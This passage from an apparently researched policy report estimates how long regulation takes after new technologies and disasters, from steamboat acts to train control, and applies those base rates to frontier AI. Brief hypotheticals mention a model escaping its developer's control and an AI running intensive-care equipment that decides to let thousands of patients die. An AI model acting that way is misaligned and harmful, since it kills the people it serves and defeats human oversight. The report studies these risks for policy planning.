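*Social Control of Technological Risks* proposes a correction to the dilemma. When a new technology causes harm in a familiar way, as reactors do through radiation, regulators can act without fully understanding the technology. They can also require several layers of protection when they don't know which part will fail. Old products found to cause harm in a previously unknown way tend to be harder to regulate, because the science is uncertain and an established industry can dispute it. The article counts the recombinant DNA precautions as a success but acknowledges that humanity may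 have been lucky.

### Which of these conditions frontier AI shares

| Condition | Nuclear power | Recombinant DNA | Embryo research | CFCs | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State ownership or funding | Yes, a monopoly until 1954 | Yes, mostly NIH grants | In part | No | No, mostly private money |
| Few actors | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, a few large producers | Yes, at the frontier |
| Agreed hazard | Yes | At first | No, but an acceptable limit | Disputed at first | In part |
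| Available substitutes | Yes, coal and oil | Yes, weakened bacteria | Hardly needed; the limit cost little | Yes for sprays, later for other uses | Few |

The clearest similarity between frontier AI and the technologies that were regulated before a disaster is the small number of actors. The six companies that signed the White House accord in September 2026 include the leading American developers, so a regulator would have few companies to inspect. But anyone can copy a model once its developer publishes the weights, and foreign developers are outside American law. Governments solved a similar international problem with CFC producers through a treaty and trade restrictions.

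The state has little control over frontier AI development. Private investors fund the models, so no agency can attach safety conditions to grants as the NIH did. Nuclear power began as a government monopoly, which Congress could give up in exchange for safety rules. Congress has no such monopoly over AI, and a company can generally release a model unless a law forbids it.

People only partly agree about the hazards of AI. As with recombinant DNA, some of the loudest warnings come from the people developing the technology. Some of the feared harms would take familiar forms, such as an epidemic or a cyberattack on a hospital. But a model escaping its developer's control would be a new kind of harm, and regulators would have little experience to guide them. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, which predates ChatGPT, listed AI among its "weakly defined" technologies. The term "AI" covers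 many different activities, so a rule can easily restrict harmless ones and miss dangerous ones. Defining frontier models by the computing power used to train them, as California does, only partly solves this problem.

The comparison with AI is weakest on substitutes. A company could replace the gas in a spray can and still sell the same deodorant. The skill that lets a model find and repair flaws in software also helps an attacker exploit them, so making the model safer may make it less useful. A developer can withhold some dangerous abilities, such as detailed help with pathogens, and still sell access to the model's other abilities. That would be closer to the use of weakened bacteria in 1976, which let most experiments continue.

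Having few companies, a government that is a major customer and an undisputed hazard is not enough to bring early rules. Spaceflight has all three, yet Congress has postponed most passenger safety rules for more than 20 years. One difference favors earlier rules for frontier AI. Many victims of a major AI incident would probably be outsiders who had never agreed to the risk, like the people under a rocket's flight path, whom Congress chose to protect first.

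## How a disaster leads to a law, and a law to an enforceable standard

After a disaster, legislators may pass no law, or they may pass one that takes years to produce an enforceable safety standard. Studies that include ordinary disasters as well as famous ones suggest that most disasters change policy very little. Laws that do pass usually lead to standards, but the wait has ranged from a few months to more than a decade.

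### Policy windows and focusing events

In the 1980s the political scientist John Kingdon tried to explain why governments ignore a problem for years and then act on it within weeks. In his account, three things develop separately: people come to see a situation as a problem, experts work out possible solutions, and the political mood changes. A big reform becomes possible when all three are favorable at once, a moment Kingdon called a policy window. Windows close quickly, so a reform usually needs a "policy entrepreneur", someone with a proposal ready and the contacts to promote it.

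Thomas Birkland, another political scientist, studied the disasters that can open a window and called them focusing events. A focusing event is sudden and fairly rare, it causes harm or shows that greater harm is possible, and officials and the public learn of it at about the same time. An oil spill fits this definition well, but asbestos disease does not, because it killed workers one by one over decades.

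Kahn (2007), in *Environmental disasters as risk regulation catalysts*, measured how fast attention to disasters fades. New York Times coverage of the disasters he tracked fell to nothing about three years after each one. The Three Mile Island nuclear accident came up 52 times in congressional hearings in 1979 and 1980, but only three times in 1987 and 1988.

### Steamboats: explosions with and without a law

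Boiler explosions on steamboats led to the first federal safety regulation in the United States. Robert Fulton began regular steamboat service on the Hudson River in 1807, and Congress passed its first steamboat safety law 31 years later, in 1838. By then the explosions had killed more than 2,000 Americans, according to *Exploding Steamboats, Senate Debates, and Technical Reports*.

Several explosions before 1838 led to bills that failed. The *Aetna* blew up in New York harbor in 1824, killing 13 people, and a House bill on whether to outlaw high-pressure boilers failed soon afterwards. Alabama required inspections in 1826 and other states followed, but Invention & Technology's *The Future Of An Explosion* calls these laws "virtually ineffective" because they covered only travel within each state. In 1830 the *Helen McGregor* exploded near Memphis, killing about 60 people. A bill to pay for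 federal inspections failed in 1832.

The *Helen McGregor* explosion led the Treasury to pay the Franklin Institute, a scientific society in Philadelphia, to find out why boilers exploded. Historians consider this the first federal research grant. The institute's engineers blew up test boilers in a quarry and disproved a popular theory that water in an overheated boiler broke down into hydrogen, which then exploded. Congress had their technical report to work from when the next big explosion came.

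On 25 April 1838, all four boilers of the steamboat *Moselle* exploded near Cincinnati, killing about 150 people. Congress enacted the Steamboat Act ten weeks later, on 7 July. But the Senate had passed its bill before the explosion (Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi, 1994, *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux*), so the disaster mainly influenced the House.

The act was weak. The U.S. Congress told federal judges to appoint inspectors who were "skilled and competent" and had no financial interest in making steam engines. Judges knew little about boilers, and most people who did worked in the industry. Inspectors received $5 per inspection. The act required "suitable" lifeboats without stating how many. The act may even have caused some explosions, according to contemporary newspaper reports described in *Blood and Steam* (2019). It required boats to open their safety valves whenever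 they stopped, but on many boats the pumps that refilled the boiler stopped with the engine. Water escaped as steam while the fire kept burning, and the dry metal overheated.

Langlois and colleagues estimated steamboat explosion rates on the western rivers from records of boats, traffic and accidents. Their yearly figures average 23 explosions per billion miles traveled by passengers and crew from 1833 to 1837, and 10 from 1839 to 1843. The rate had already halved in the decade before the 1838 act, from 44 in the late 1820s, and their statistical analysis found no effect of the act beyond this existing trend.

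Further large explosions did not quickly lead to a new law. The *A. N. Johnson* killed at least 70 people in December 1847, and the *Louisiana* killed about 150 at New Orleans in November 1849. A judicial investigation into the *Louisiana* proposed that a board of engineers choose the inspectors, but Congress took almost three years to act.

On 28 July 1852 the *Henry Clay* caught fire on the Hudson after racing a rival boat. It had about 500 passengers and two lifeboats, and at least 70 people died. Congress passed a much stronger steamboat act 33 days later, on 30 August. The fire was the last of many disasters before the act. Seven boiler explosions had killed more than 700 people in the eight months before it passed, according to Encyclopedia.com's *Steamboat Act of 1852*. The fire happened close to the New York newspapers, while most of the explosions had happened on distant rivers.

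In its 1852 act, the U.S. Congress listed permitted boiler materials, required a water-pressure test, set numbers of lifeboats and required licenses for pilots and engineers. It also withheld a steamer's license until the owner had met the fire-safety requirements, which is a form of release approval. The act took effect on 1 January 1853, only four months after it passed. *The New Steamboat Law*, published in Scientific American later that year, includes a claim by one of the law's promoters that no passenger had died on the Mississippi or its tributaries since the act took effect. That was probably close to the truth. The rates from Langlois and colleagues imply that explosions on the western rivers killed about 240 people in 1852 and 10 in 1853, and some of the 10 may have been crew.

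Explosions fell from an average of 8 per billion miles in 1848–1852 to 2.4 in 1853–1857 and stayed low, although the death rate rose again after 1857. The law was not responsible for the whole drop, because in the years just before it passed, owners had begun to install better water gauges and a pump that worked while the boat was docked. Langlois and colleagues suggest that the government may have done more for safety by funding and publishing research than by regulating.

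Even the deadliest steamboat accident did not bring a quick law. The *Sultana*, which could legally carry 376 people, exploded on the Mississippi in April 1865 with more than 2,000 aboard, most of them Union soldiers returning from Confederate prison camps. Estimates of the dead range from about 1,200 to 1,800. According to the U.S. Coast Guard, the captain was in too much of a hurry to have a damaged boiler properly repaired. Congress did not pass its next major steamboat law until 28 February 1871, almost six years later.

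The *Sultana* explosion drew less attention because Americans were reading about the end of the Civil War and Abraham Lincoln's murder less than two weeks earlier. The gap in the law was also harder to see, because the 1852 act already covered unsafe boilers but local officials had not enforced it. The 1871 act therefore concentrated on enforcement, creating a central office in Washington where one official oversaw the inspectors in all districts.

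| Disaster | Deaths | Next major federal steamboat law | Time until that law |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Aetna*, May 1824 | 13 | July 1838 | 14 years |
| *Helen McGregor*, February 1830 | About 60 | July 1838 | 8 years |
| *Moselle*, April 1838 | About 150 | July 1838 | 10 weeks |
| *Louisiana*, November 1849 | About 150 | August 1852 | 33 months |
| *Henry Clay*, July 1852 | At least 70 | August 1852 | 33 days |
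| *Sultana*, April 1865 | 1,200 to 1,800 | February 1871 | 70 months |

The number of deaths in a disaster does not predict how long a law takes to follow. The explosions of the *Moselle* and the *Louisiana* killed about the same number of people, but a law came sooner after the *Moselle* because a bill was already halfway through Congress.

### Counting the disasters that changed nothing

A history of steamboat law would naturally mention the *Moselle* and leave out the *A. N. Johnson*. Researchers often make the same choice deliberately. Matejova's *Silver Linings*, for example, examines three of "the most impactful oil spills in recent history" to show how disasters can bring reform. Such cases can explain how a disaster leads to a law, but not how often. Reform has also failed after plenty of disasters. In December 2012 a gunman killed 26 people, 20 of them young children, at Sandy Hook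 Elementary School in Connecticut. Four months later a bill to expand background checks on gun buyers failed in the Senate, with 54 of the 60 votes it needed.

A better method is to list the disasters first and then look for the laws. *Under which conditions do extreme events support a paradigm shift* (Glaus, Gavilano and Ingold, 2024) identifies 13 major floods in Switzerland between 1848 and 2020 and finds that only three, in 1868, 1987 and 2005, contributed to a fundamental change in flood policy. The main laws came nine years after the 1868 flood and four years after the 1987 flood.

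These three floods, in 1868, 1987 and 2005, caused the most economic damage, between 1.3 and 2.8 billion Swiss francs in modern values. Organized groups also already wanted the change. Before 1868, for instance, the Swiss Forestry Association had been warning that cutting down forests made floods worse. The death toll did not separate the three from other floods. The 1868 flood killed 50 people, but the 1987 and 2005 floods killed eight and six, while a 1910 flood that killed 27 led to minor adjustments. Press and parliamentary attention was unusually high only after the 2005 flood.

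Three out of 13 may be too high. Glaus and colleagues relied partly on historians' judgments about what each flood had caused, and the policy change they link to the 2005 flood began in the late 1990s. The flood of 1876 is relevant to states that have just passed an AI law. It affected half of Switzerland's cantons, but politicians reacted cautiously because recent legal reforms had already met most of the demand for action.

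*Exposure to natural hazard events unassociated with policy change* (Nohrstedt, Mazzoleni and colleagues, 2021) tests whether natural disasters were associated with changes in disaster preparedness across 85 countries. Each country had rated its own progress on 22 preparedness activities from 1 (minor) to 5 (comprehensive). The study compares the change in these ratings between 2007–2011 and 2011–2015 with the number of disasters in the first period, the deaths, the people affected and the economic losses, all relative to the country's long-term average.

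Countries with unusually frequent or severe disasters did not improve more than the others. The correlations were very weak and slightly negative. Japan reported no change after the 2011 earthquake and tsunami, while Chile, which had also suffered very large losses, reported the second-largest improvement. The main weakness of the study is that officials graded their own governments. The ratings also cover general preparedness, so a country could pass an important law on one hazard and hardly change its score.

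A later study of cities, *Exploring disaster impacts on adaptation actions in 549 cities worldwide* (Nohrstedt, Hileman and colleagues, 2022), found a small effect. It compared 673 disasters with 3,604 adaptation measures that cities reported in 2018 and 2019. Deaths had almost no relationship with the number of measures. Larger economic losses were associated with more measures against the same type of disaster, but only in countries with stable politics and a civil service that appoints people on merit. The losses may not be the cause, because these countries tend to be rich and so have both more property to lose and more capable governments.

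Natural disasters are an imperfect comparison for AI because no company produces them. After an industrial accident, the public can blame a company and legislators can regulate it, but the company can also lobby against regulation. Kahn's study of Congress is a closer comparison because it covers industrial disasters. It examined how members of the House of Representatives voted on 380 environmental measures between 1973 and 2002. Fifteen of these votes came soon after one of five disasters: the discovery of toxic waste at Love Canal in New York, Three Mile Island, Bhopal, Chernobyl and the Exxon Valdez oil spill.

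Kahn compared each member's votes on these 15 measures with the same member's other environmental votes. On average, members were 5.4 percentage points less likely to take the pro-environment side on a measure connected with a disaster. Support rose by 15 points after Love Canal, which led to a large federal program to clean up toxic waste, but fell by 27 points after Chernobyl.

The likely explanation is that the disaster bills were more ambitious. Their sponsors had voted for the environment 73 percent of the time over their careers, against 57 percent for sponsors of other bills. When Kahn controlled for the sponsor's voting record, the negative effect almost disappeared. So disasters encouraged the strongest supporters of regulation to ask for more than moderate members would accept, rather than turning members against regulation.

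Kahn's result is compatible with disasters leading to laws. He emphasized in *Environmental Disasters Reduce the Likelihood of Pro-Green Votes by Members of Congress* (2007), a summary from his university, that regulation had not decreased. His data came from an environmental group's list of important votes, which mostly left out measures that nearly everyone supported. One measure with that level of support was the oil-spill liability bill that the House passed by 375 votes to 5 after the Exxon Valdez spill. The House and Senate had disagreed over such a bill since 1975.

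None of these studies measured the chance that a major technological accident leads to a binding law, but together they give good reason to doubt that a higher death toll makes a law much more likely. Economic damage was more clearly linked to reform in both the Swiss and the city studies, which is a reason to take the $1 billion part of the threshold for a major incident as seriously as the 50 deaths.

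### The dispute over AI warning shots

People who worry about advanced AI often call a limited disaster a "warning shot". AI Impacts defines the term strictly, as a global catastrophe that makes people more concerned about even worse ones. Most writers use it for any event that makes the dangers of AI obvious to politicians and the public.

Many of them expect a warning shot to bring regulation. They argue that politicians find the idea of AI killing thousands of people too much like science fiction to act on, and that a real disaster would remove this doubt. Chernobyl is one of their best examples. Within five months of the explosion, governments agreed on two treaties, one requiring countries to warn each other of nuclear accidents and the other on emergency assistance.

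Holly Elmore, founder of PauseAI US, which campaigns for a halt to frontier AI development, thinks it is a fantasy to expect a disaster to lead to regulation by itself. She imagines an AI system that controls intensive-care equipment and decides to let several thousand patients die. One hospital blames a power failure, another blames a faulty software update, and lawyers look for explanations that protect their clients. By the time investigators find the real cause, most of the public has stopped following the story. She argues that an event works as a warning only if people already know what it would mean, can recognize it quickly and know what to do next, so campaigners have to persuade the public before the disaster.

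Elmore is right that preparation matters. The Senate had passed a steamboat bill before the *Moselle* exploded, and Congress had been working on a drug bill for four years before Elixir Sulfanilamide. Before Chernobyl, the International Atomic Energy Agency already had the experts and lawyers to draft the treaties, and the Soviet Union was a member. COVID-19 supports her point about confusion. It killed millions of people, but scientists and governments still disagree about whether the virus came from a laboratory. AI Impacts found no significant policy change on risky virus research by the end of 2023, and the US government did not order a broad pause in funding for the most dangerous experiments until May 2025.

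The evidence is weaker for her emphasis on educating the public. The people who had prepared reforms before the *Moselle* exploded were senators and engineers, and in Switzerland they were foresters and officials. Public anger helped them at the right moment, but the public had not needed to understand boilers or river engineering in advance. The most important preparation in these cases was a written proposal with organized support. Disasters can also lead to measures that nobody had prepared. After the elixir deaths, Congress added safety review to a bill that had not included it.

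Another group argues that binding AI laws could pass without a deadly disaster. They think people are already becoming more concerned about AI, and that smaller incidents, job losses or deliberate campaigns could create enough political pressure. Some add that older technologies are the wrong comparison, because a car crash or an oil spill did not threaten the politicians who decided whether to regulate, while a sufficiently dangerous AI could kill them along with everyone else. They expect politicians who understand this to treat AI like a military threat.

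The Three Mile Island accident caused no deaths, but it still changed public opinion and regulation. The share of Americans in favor of building more nuclear plants fell from 57 to 46 percent within about two months. On 29 November 1979, eight months after the accident, the House voted on two responses that Kahn lists. It rejected a six-month ban on new construction permits by 254 votes to 135, and adopted, by 217 to 161, a requirement for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to report which reactors met its safety rules. The ban would have been partly symbolic, because the commission had already suspended new construction permits until it had studied the accident. The commission also tightened its rules for training and emergency planning. It could do both without a new law because it already had the power to license reactors.

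California and New York have also passed laws imposing disclosure duties for frontier AI without waiting for a mass-casualty event. The argument that fear for their own lives will make politicians act is less convincing. American and Soviet leaders understood by 1946 that nuclear weapons could destroy their countries, and both proposed to give them up, but they could not agree on enforcement. Their first treaty to limit nuclear testing came in August 1963, ten months after the Cuban missile crisis had nearly led to war. The two countries kept competing even though they recognized the danger, and AI companies and governments are also competing.

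So each side is right about a different level of regulation. Non-lethal incidents and public concern can be enough to produce a disclosure requirement, but rules that set a safety level or require approval before release have more often needed deaths, a ready proposal or an agency that already wanted the power, and sometimes all three.

### Why writing a standard takes years

Some laws contain the safety requirements themselves, as the 1852 act did, and can take effect within months. California and New York also wrote their main AI duties into statute. Other laws require an agency to write the requirements, which starts a second process.

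In 2012 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined how long OSHA, the federal workplace regulator, had taken to develop 58 important safety and health standards issued between 1981 and 2010. The average was seven years and nine months, with a range from 15 months to about 19 years. GAO counted from when OSHA began work on a standard to when it issued the final rule, so these times leave out any years before OSHA started and any time employers had to comply afterwards.

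OSHA is slower than most agencies, partly because courts examine its evidence more strictly. An earlier GAO report, from 2009, covered 16 rules from four other agencies. The rules took about four years on average, ranging from about one year to nearly 14. The GAO chose them as case studies, so the average is only a rough guide.

OSHA's limit on silica dust, which scars the lungs of people who cut stone and concrete, shows why a standard can take two decades to become enforceable. The agency put a stricter limit on its agenda in 1997. It first had to show that workers faced a significant risk, and that each affected industry could afford to comply and had the technology to do it. In 2003 it consulted a panel of small businesses, as a 1996 law requires. In February 2011 it sent a draft to the White House, which normally has 90 days to review a rule but kept this one for two and a half years.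 OSHA published the proposal in September 2013, held public hearings, considered thousands of comments and issued the final rule in March 2016. Industry groups and unions both sued. Enforcement began in September 2017 for construction and in June 2018 for most other employers.

Each of these steps has a purpose. Industry comments can reveal that a rule will not work, and court review stops an agency from claiming powers that Congress did not give it. But each step also gives opponents another chance to delay, and a new administration can change the agency's priorities halfway through, and both of these problems affected the airbag rule.

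Deadlines in the law help only partly. After the 2008 financial crisis, Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act, which required or allowed agencies to write hundreds of financial rules. The law firm Davis Polk tracked 390 of them. Five years after the act, agencies had finished 247, or 63 percent, and had not even proposed 83. Financial rules differ from safety standards in many ways, but this is one of the few cases in which someone counted how many of a law's rules were finished after a fixed time.

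### Positive train control

On 12 September 2008 a commuter train passed a red signal at Chatsworth, in Los Angeles, and hit a freight train head-on. The engineer had been texting. Twenty-five people died, half the default threshold for a major incident.

The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents but cannot make rules, had been recommending automatic protection against this kind of mistake since about 1970. In the modern version, positive train control, a computer in the locomotive receives signals and speed limits by radio, compares them with the train's position and speed, and applies the brakes if the engineer does not. Railroads had tested such systems but installed them on few lines, mainly because of the cost.

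President George W. Bush signed the Rail Safety Improvement Act on 16 October 2008, 34 days after the crash. The law came quickly because both chambers had already passed versions of a rail safety bill before the crash. The steamboat act of 1852 had come almost exactly as fast, for a similar reason. The 2008 act required positive train control by the end of 2015 on main lines that carried passengers or certain very poisonous chemicals.

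The Federal Railroad Administration issued its detailed rule in January 2010, only 15 months later. Installing the equipment took most of the time. Railroads had to equip thousands of locomotives, map their tracks precisely, get radio frequencies and write software that let one company's trains run safely on another's lines. In 2013 the Federal Communications Commission stopped them from putting up new antennas for about a year while it worked out how to protect historic and tribal sites.

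By 2015 most railroads were going to miss the deadline. They warned that they would have to stop carrying passengers and dangerous chemicals rather than break the law. Congress gave in that October and moved the deadline to the end of 2018, with up to two more years for railroads that had made enough progress. Positive train control was not working on all 57,536 required miles of track until December 2020, 12 years after the act. During those 12 years, three derailments that it could have prevented, in New York, Philadelphia and Washington state, killed 15 people.

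The railroads' complaint about the cost was reasonable, since the Federal Railroad Administration itself estimated that positive train control would cost about 20 times as much as its safety benefits were worth. The rule also illustrates a risk of legislating soon after a disaster, when Congress may choose the remedy for the last accident without asking whether the money would save more lives elsewhere.

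| Requirement | Law enacted | Fully in force | Lag | What companies had to do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steamboat boilers and crews | August 1852 | January 1853 | 4 months | Use mostly existing equipment |
| First federal car standards | September 1966 | January 1968 | 16 months | Adopt mostly existing practice |
| Chemical accident prevention near plants | November 1990 | June 1999 | 8.5 years | Assess hazards under a new agency rule |
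| Positive train control | October 2008 | December 2020 | 12 years | Develop and install a new system |
| Double hulls for oil tankers | August 1990 | January 2015 | 24 years | Replace or rebuild ships |

The lag is shortest when a law requires something that companies can already do. A law requiring frontier AI companies to run existing tests could take effect quickly. Requiring them to prove that a model cannot escape their control would take longer, as positive train control did, because nobody yet has a reliable way to do it. AI companies do have one advantage over railroads and shipowners, which is that they can change a model on their own servers within days and have no fleet of old equipment to replace.

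### Emergency powers

An agency with emergency powers can act much faster. Six days after the Chatsworth crash, California's utilities regulator banned train operators from using mobile phones on duty. A federal emergency order with similar limits took effect on 27 October 2008, about six weeks after the crash. These bans addressed the immediate cause and needed no new equipment, but they depended on operators obeying them.

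Aviation regulators can also stop the use of a product. When a Boeing 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia in October 2018, killing 189 people, the FAA responded with new instructions for pilots. A second 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia on 10 March 2019, killing 157. The FAA grounded the model three days later, after China, the European Union and others had done so. Congress did not reform the certification of new aircraft until December 2020, 21 months after the second crash.

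Agencies can also skip the usual public comment period if they have "good cause", such as an urgent danger. The GAO found that agencies issued about 35 percent of major federal rules between 2003 and 2010 without first publishing a proposal, although many of these rules had nothing to do with emergencies.

Courts limit the shortcuts agencies can take to issue rules quickly. OSHA can issue an emergency standard without following the normal procedure if workers face a "grave danger", but it is supposed to replace the standard with a permanent one within six months. The agency issued nine emergency standards between 1971 and 1983, then none until the COVID-19 pandemic. Opponents challenged six of the nine in court, and only one of the six survived. In November 2021 OSHA ordered large employers to require vaccination or regular testing. The Supreme Court blocked the order ten weeks later because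 it thought Congress had probably not given the agency such broad power.

The FAA could ground the 737 MAX in three days because Congress had given it authority over aircraft decades earlier. If a technology has no regulator when the disaster happens, legislators first have to create one or give the job to an existing agency. The regulator then has to hire people who understand the technology.

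## Turning the histories into base rates

Eleven technologies, from steamboats to private spaceflight, have a usable deployment date. For nine of them, a national government imposed a standard on one of the top two rungs of the ladder of rules (one rung is required testing or a set safety level, and the other is release approval). The time from deployment to that standard ranged from zero to 72 years, with a median of 31.

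The table lists each technology once, in one country. "First serious harm" means the earliest well-documented death, injury or comparable damage. The table excludes ordinary medicines and chemical plants because they have no clear date of first deployment. For asbestos, the starting date is 1879, when large-scale mining began in Quebec.

| Technology | Deployed | First serious harm | Law or rule adopted | Standard in force | Deployment to standard | Harm to law |
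|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steamboats, US | 1807 | By 1824 | 1838 | 1838 | 31 years | 14 years |
| Asbestos, Britain | 1879 | 1898 | 1931 | 1931 | 52 years | 33 years |
| Diphtheria antitoxin, US | 1895 | 1901 | 1902 | 1903 | 8 years | 8 months |
| Cars, US | 1896 | 1899 | 1966 | 1968 | 72 years | 67 years |
| Aircraft, US | 1903 | 1908 | 1926 | 1926 | 23 years | 18 years |
| PCBs, US | 1929 | 1937 | 1976 | 1979 | 50 years | 39 years |
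| CFCs, US | 1931 | 1985 | 1978 | 1978 | 47 years | Rule came first |
| Nuclear power, US | 1957 | 1979 | 1954 | 1954 | 0 | Law came first |
| Recombinant DNA research, US | 1973 | None known | None | None | 53+ years | No harm, no law |
| IVF and embryo research, Britain | 1978 | None comparable | 1990 | 1991 | 13 years | Law came first |
| Private crewed spaceflight, US | 2004 | 2014 | None | None | 22+ years | 12+ years |

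Nuclear power counts as zero because Congress required licenses three years before the first large plant opened. A plus sign marks a technology that still had no such standard in December 2026.

### How far the starting date moves the answer

Measuring from mass or commercial use shortens the lags for cars and aircraft, but the median stays at 31 years because the median case is steamboats, which carried paying passengers from the beginning. Measuring from the first serious harm lowers the median to 25.5 years, but only six technologies had a serious harm before they had a standard.

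The answer changes much more when the forecaster counts weaker rules, or measures a different lag.

| From | To | Cases | Median | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deployment | First national standard | 9 | 31 years | 0 to 72 years |
| Mass or commercial use | First national standard | 9 | 31 years | 0 to 59 years |
| First serious harm | First national standard | 6 | 25.5 years | 2 to 68 years |
| Deployment | First binding rule of any kind, including state and local rules | 11 | 13 years | 0 to 52 years |
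| Disaster | Law that responded to it | 12 | 13.5 months | 33 days to 6 years |
| Law | Standard in force | 12 | 14.5 months | 0 to 24 years |

The 12 disasters are the *Moselle* and *Henry Clay* steamboat accidents, the St. Louis antitoxin deaths, Elixir Sulfanilamide, thalidomide, the airliner crashes of 1935 and 1956, Seveso, Bhopal, the Exxon Valdez, the Chatsworth train crash and the second 737 MAX crash. They are on the list because each led to a law, so the median of 13.5 months describes only how long a law took when one passed. The Swiss flood study, in which three of 13 floods changed policy, is a better guide to how often a disaster does so.

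This objection applies less to law-to-standard lags, because most laws eventually take effect. Half of the 12 laws were in force within about 14 months, but three took more than eight years.

### How often the harm came first

The dates also give a base rate for the order of events. Of the nine technologies that have a national standard, six had caused some serious harm before the standard came. If we count only harm that totals at least 50 deaths, the number falls to four: steamboats, cars, aircraft and, almost certainly, asbestos. Only steamboats had a single event that killed at least 50 people in the country that set the standard. About 60 people died in the *Helen McGregor* disaster, eight years before the act of 1838.

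This count can also include ordinary medicines and chemical plants, because it does not require a deployment date. Elixir Sulfanilamide killed 105 people before Congress required safety review, and Bhopal killed thousands before the United States required accident prevention at chemical plants. With these two cases included, the count is three out of 11, if a foreign disaster like Bhopal qualifies.

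The same histories support a base rate for "harm first" of about 67 percent or about 27 percent, depending on whether the harm must meet the default threshold for a major incident. The rates differ because most of the technologies that killed many people before regulation killed them a few at a time, which would not have met that threshold.

### An attempt from 2013

The pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen made a similar attempt in notes from June 2013. He distinguished regulatory delay, when a working technology has to wait for permission, from regulatory lag, when rules arrive after people are already using a technology. He found that almost all the research on timing concerned heavily regulated industries such as insurance and utilities, so he estimated the lags for three digital technologies himself.

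Computer crime began with the telephone network. By 1971 hobbyists were selling "blue boxes", which imitated the network's signaling tones to make free calls. Congress passed the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act in 1986, about 15 years later, and serious enforcement began around 1990.

High-speed trading, in which computers buy and sell shares in fractions of a second, became possible in 1998 and grew rapidly from 2005. After the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when American share prices plunged and recovered within minutes, the Securities and Exchange Commission took about a month to publish new rules for halting trade in individual stocks. It could act this quickly because it already regulated the exchanges. But the United States still had no law on high-speed trading in 2013.

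For self-driving cars, Gwern counted from 2005, when several vehicles finished a desert race organized by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Nevada passed the first law six years later, in 2011.

Gwern concluded that governments respond on about the timescale of political cycles, so an AI could become very powerful over five years or more without meaningful political control. His cases resemble frontier AI more closely than asbestos does, and their lags are shorter than the 31-year median. But there are only three cases, and one may not be a lag at all. Nevada passed its law at Google's urging to let companies test driverless cars, so by his own definition it ended a delay. The lag for high-speed trading had not ended when he wrote. European rules requiring such traders to obtain authorization took effect in January 2018, 20 years after his starting date.

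### Technologies that are still waiting

The median of 31 years leaves out recombinant DNA research and private spaceflight, which have no national standard yet. Medical researchers have the same problem when a study ends while some patients are still alive. Alligon, Mahlaoui and Bouaziz (2024), in *Pitfalls in time-to-event analysis of registry data*, measured the error from leaving out such cases by simulating 1,000 patients, about 31 percent of whom were right-censored, meaning that follow-up ended before the event occurred. The true median time to the event was 25. Dropping the censored patients gave an estimate of 22.1, while the standard method for including them gave 25.1.

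This method, the Kaplan-Meier estimator, goes through the events in order of waiting time. At each one, it calculates the share of cases still waiting that did not have the event then, and it multiplies these shares together. A censored case counts as waiting until its observation ends. Private spaceflight, observed for 22 years without a standard, is therefore included in the calculation at 13 years, when British embryo research got its standard, but not at 23 years, when American aircraft got theirs.

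With all 11 technologies included, the median time to a standard rises from 31 years to 47. About 52 percent still had no standard after 31 years, and about 42 percent had none after 47.

That increase depends on how a forecaster treats recombinant DNA. Congress dropped its bills on the research in the late 1970s as fears of an epidemic faded, and it may never pass a law. *A note on competing risks in survival data analysis* (Satagopan, Ben-Porat and colleagues, 2004) explains that the Kaplan-Meier method assumes the reason for censoring is unrelated to when the event would have happened. For recombinant DNA the two are closely related, because the apparent safety of the research removed the pressure for a law.

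One solution is to treat the loss of interest as a competing event, meaning one that prevents the event being studied. Alligon and colleagues cite a study of transplant patients in which the estimated five-year risk of relapse was 51.5 percent when the researchers treated deaths as censoring, and 31.6 percent when they treated them as a competing event. But for the 11 technologies, the median is 47 years either way. That median is a weak basis for a forecast, because leaving out recombinant DNA brings it back to 31 years.

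The same data show nine standards in a combined 371 years of waiting across the 11 technologies, or about 0.024 per year. With so few events, the 95 percent range is wide, roughly 0.01 to 0.05. Counting the first binding rule of any kind, including state and local ones, doubles the estimate to about 0.05.

### What 11 hand-picked cases can show

These cases are on the list because someone wrote about their accidents or laws, so they are not a random sample of technologies. Bicycles and microwave ovens are missing, as are thousands of products that caused little harm and attracted little attention.

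Hand-picking cases can also make a pattern look neater than the evidence supports. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), which proposes outside audits of AI companies, argues that many industries accepted rigorous oversight only after serious incidents. Its examples are American aviation and the drug laws that followed the sulfanilamide and thalidomide disasters. But the Air Commerce Act of 1926 fits poorly, since airlines and manufacturers wanted federal rules for commercial reasons.

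A fairer approach is to set the criteria first and then search for every case that meets them. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *AI-relevant regulatory precedents* comes closer to this. It searched systematically for American regulations that could be relevant to AI and scored them and their agencies on five variables, including expertise, enforcement and risk assessment. But it looked for useful models of regulation, so it did not measure how long the rules took.

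The cases are also not independent. Cars, CFCs and PCBs entered use between 1896 and 1931, yet all three received their first American standards between 1968 and 1979, when Congress was creating new regulatory agencies and giving them broad powers. Their lags of 72, 47 and 50 years may reflect that period more than the technologies themselves. If that wave of regulation had come 20 years earlier, each lag would have been 20 years shorter.

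Even if the cases were random and independent, 11 would be too few for a precise estimate. A major incident coming before standards in 3 of 11 cases would be compatible with a true frequency anywhere between 6 and 61 percent.

The cases are more useful for disproving general claims than for estimating base rates. Nuclear power and CFCs show that binding rules can come before visible harm, and cars show that more than a million people can die before national design standards arrive. The cases also show that the answer depends heavily on the definition, and a better sample wouldn't change that.

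### Two competing events

In a simple model, legislators enact a particular safety law at a constant yearly rate *a*, and major incidents happen at a constant yearly rate *m*, independently of the law. A yearly rate is slightly higher than the probability that the event happens within a year. For example, a rate of 0.4 means a 33 percent chance, because 1 − exp(−0.4) is about 0.33.

In any short period in which one of the two events happens, the chance that it is the enactment is *a* divided by *a* + *m*. With constant rates, this share never changes, so it is also the overall chance:

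P(enactment before incident) = a / (a + m)

But a law protects nobody until someone can enforce it. If enforcement begins *d* years after enactment, there must also be no incident during those years, and the chance of that is exp(−md):

P(enforcement before incident) = a / (a + m) × exp(−md)

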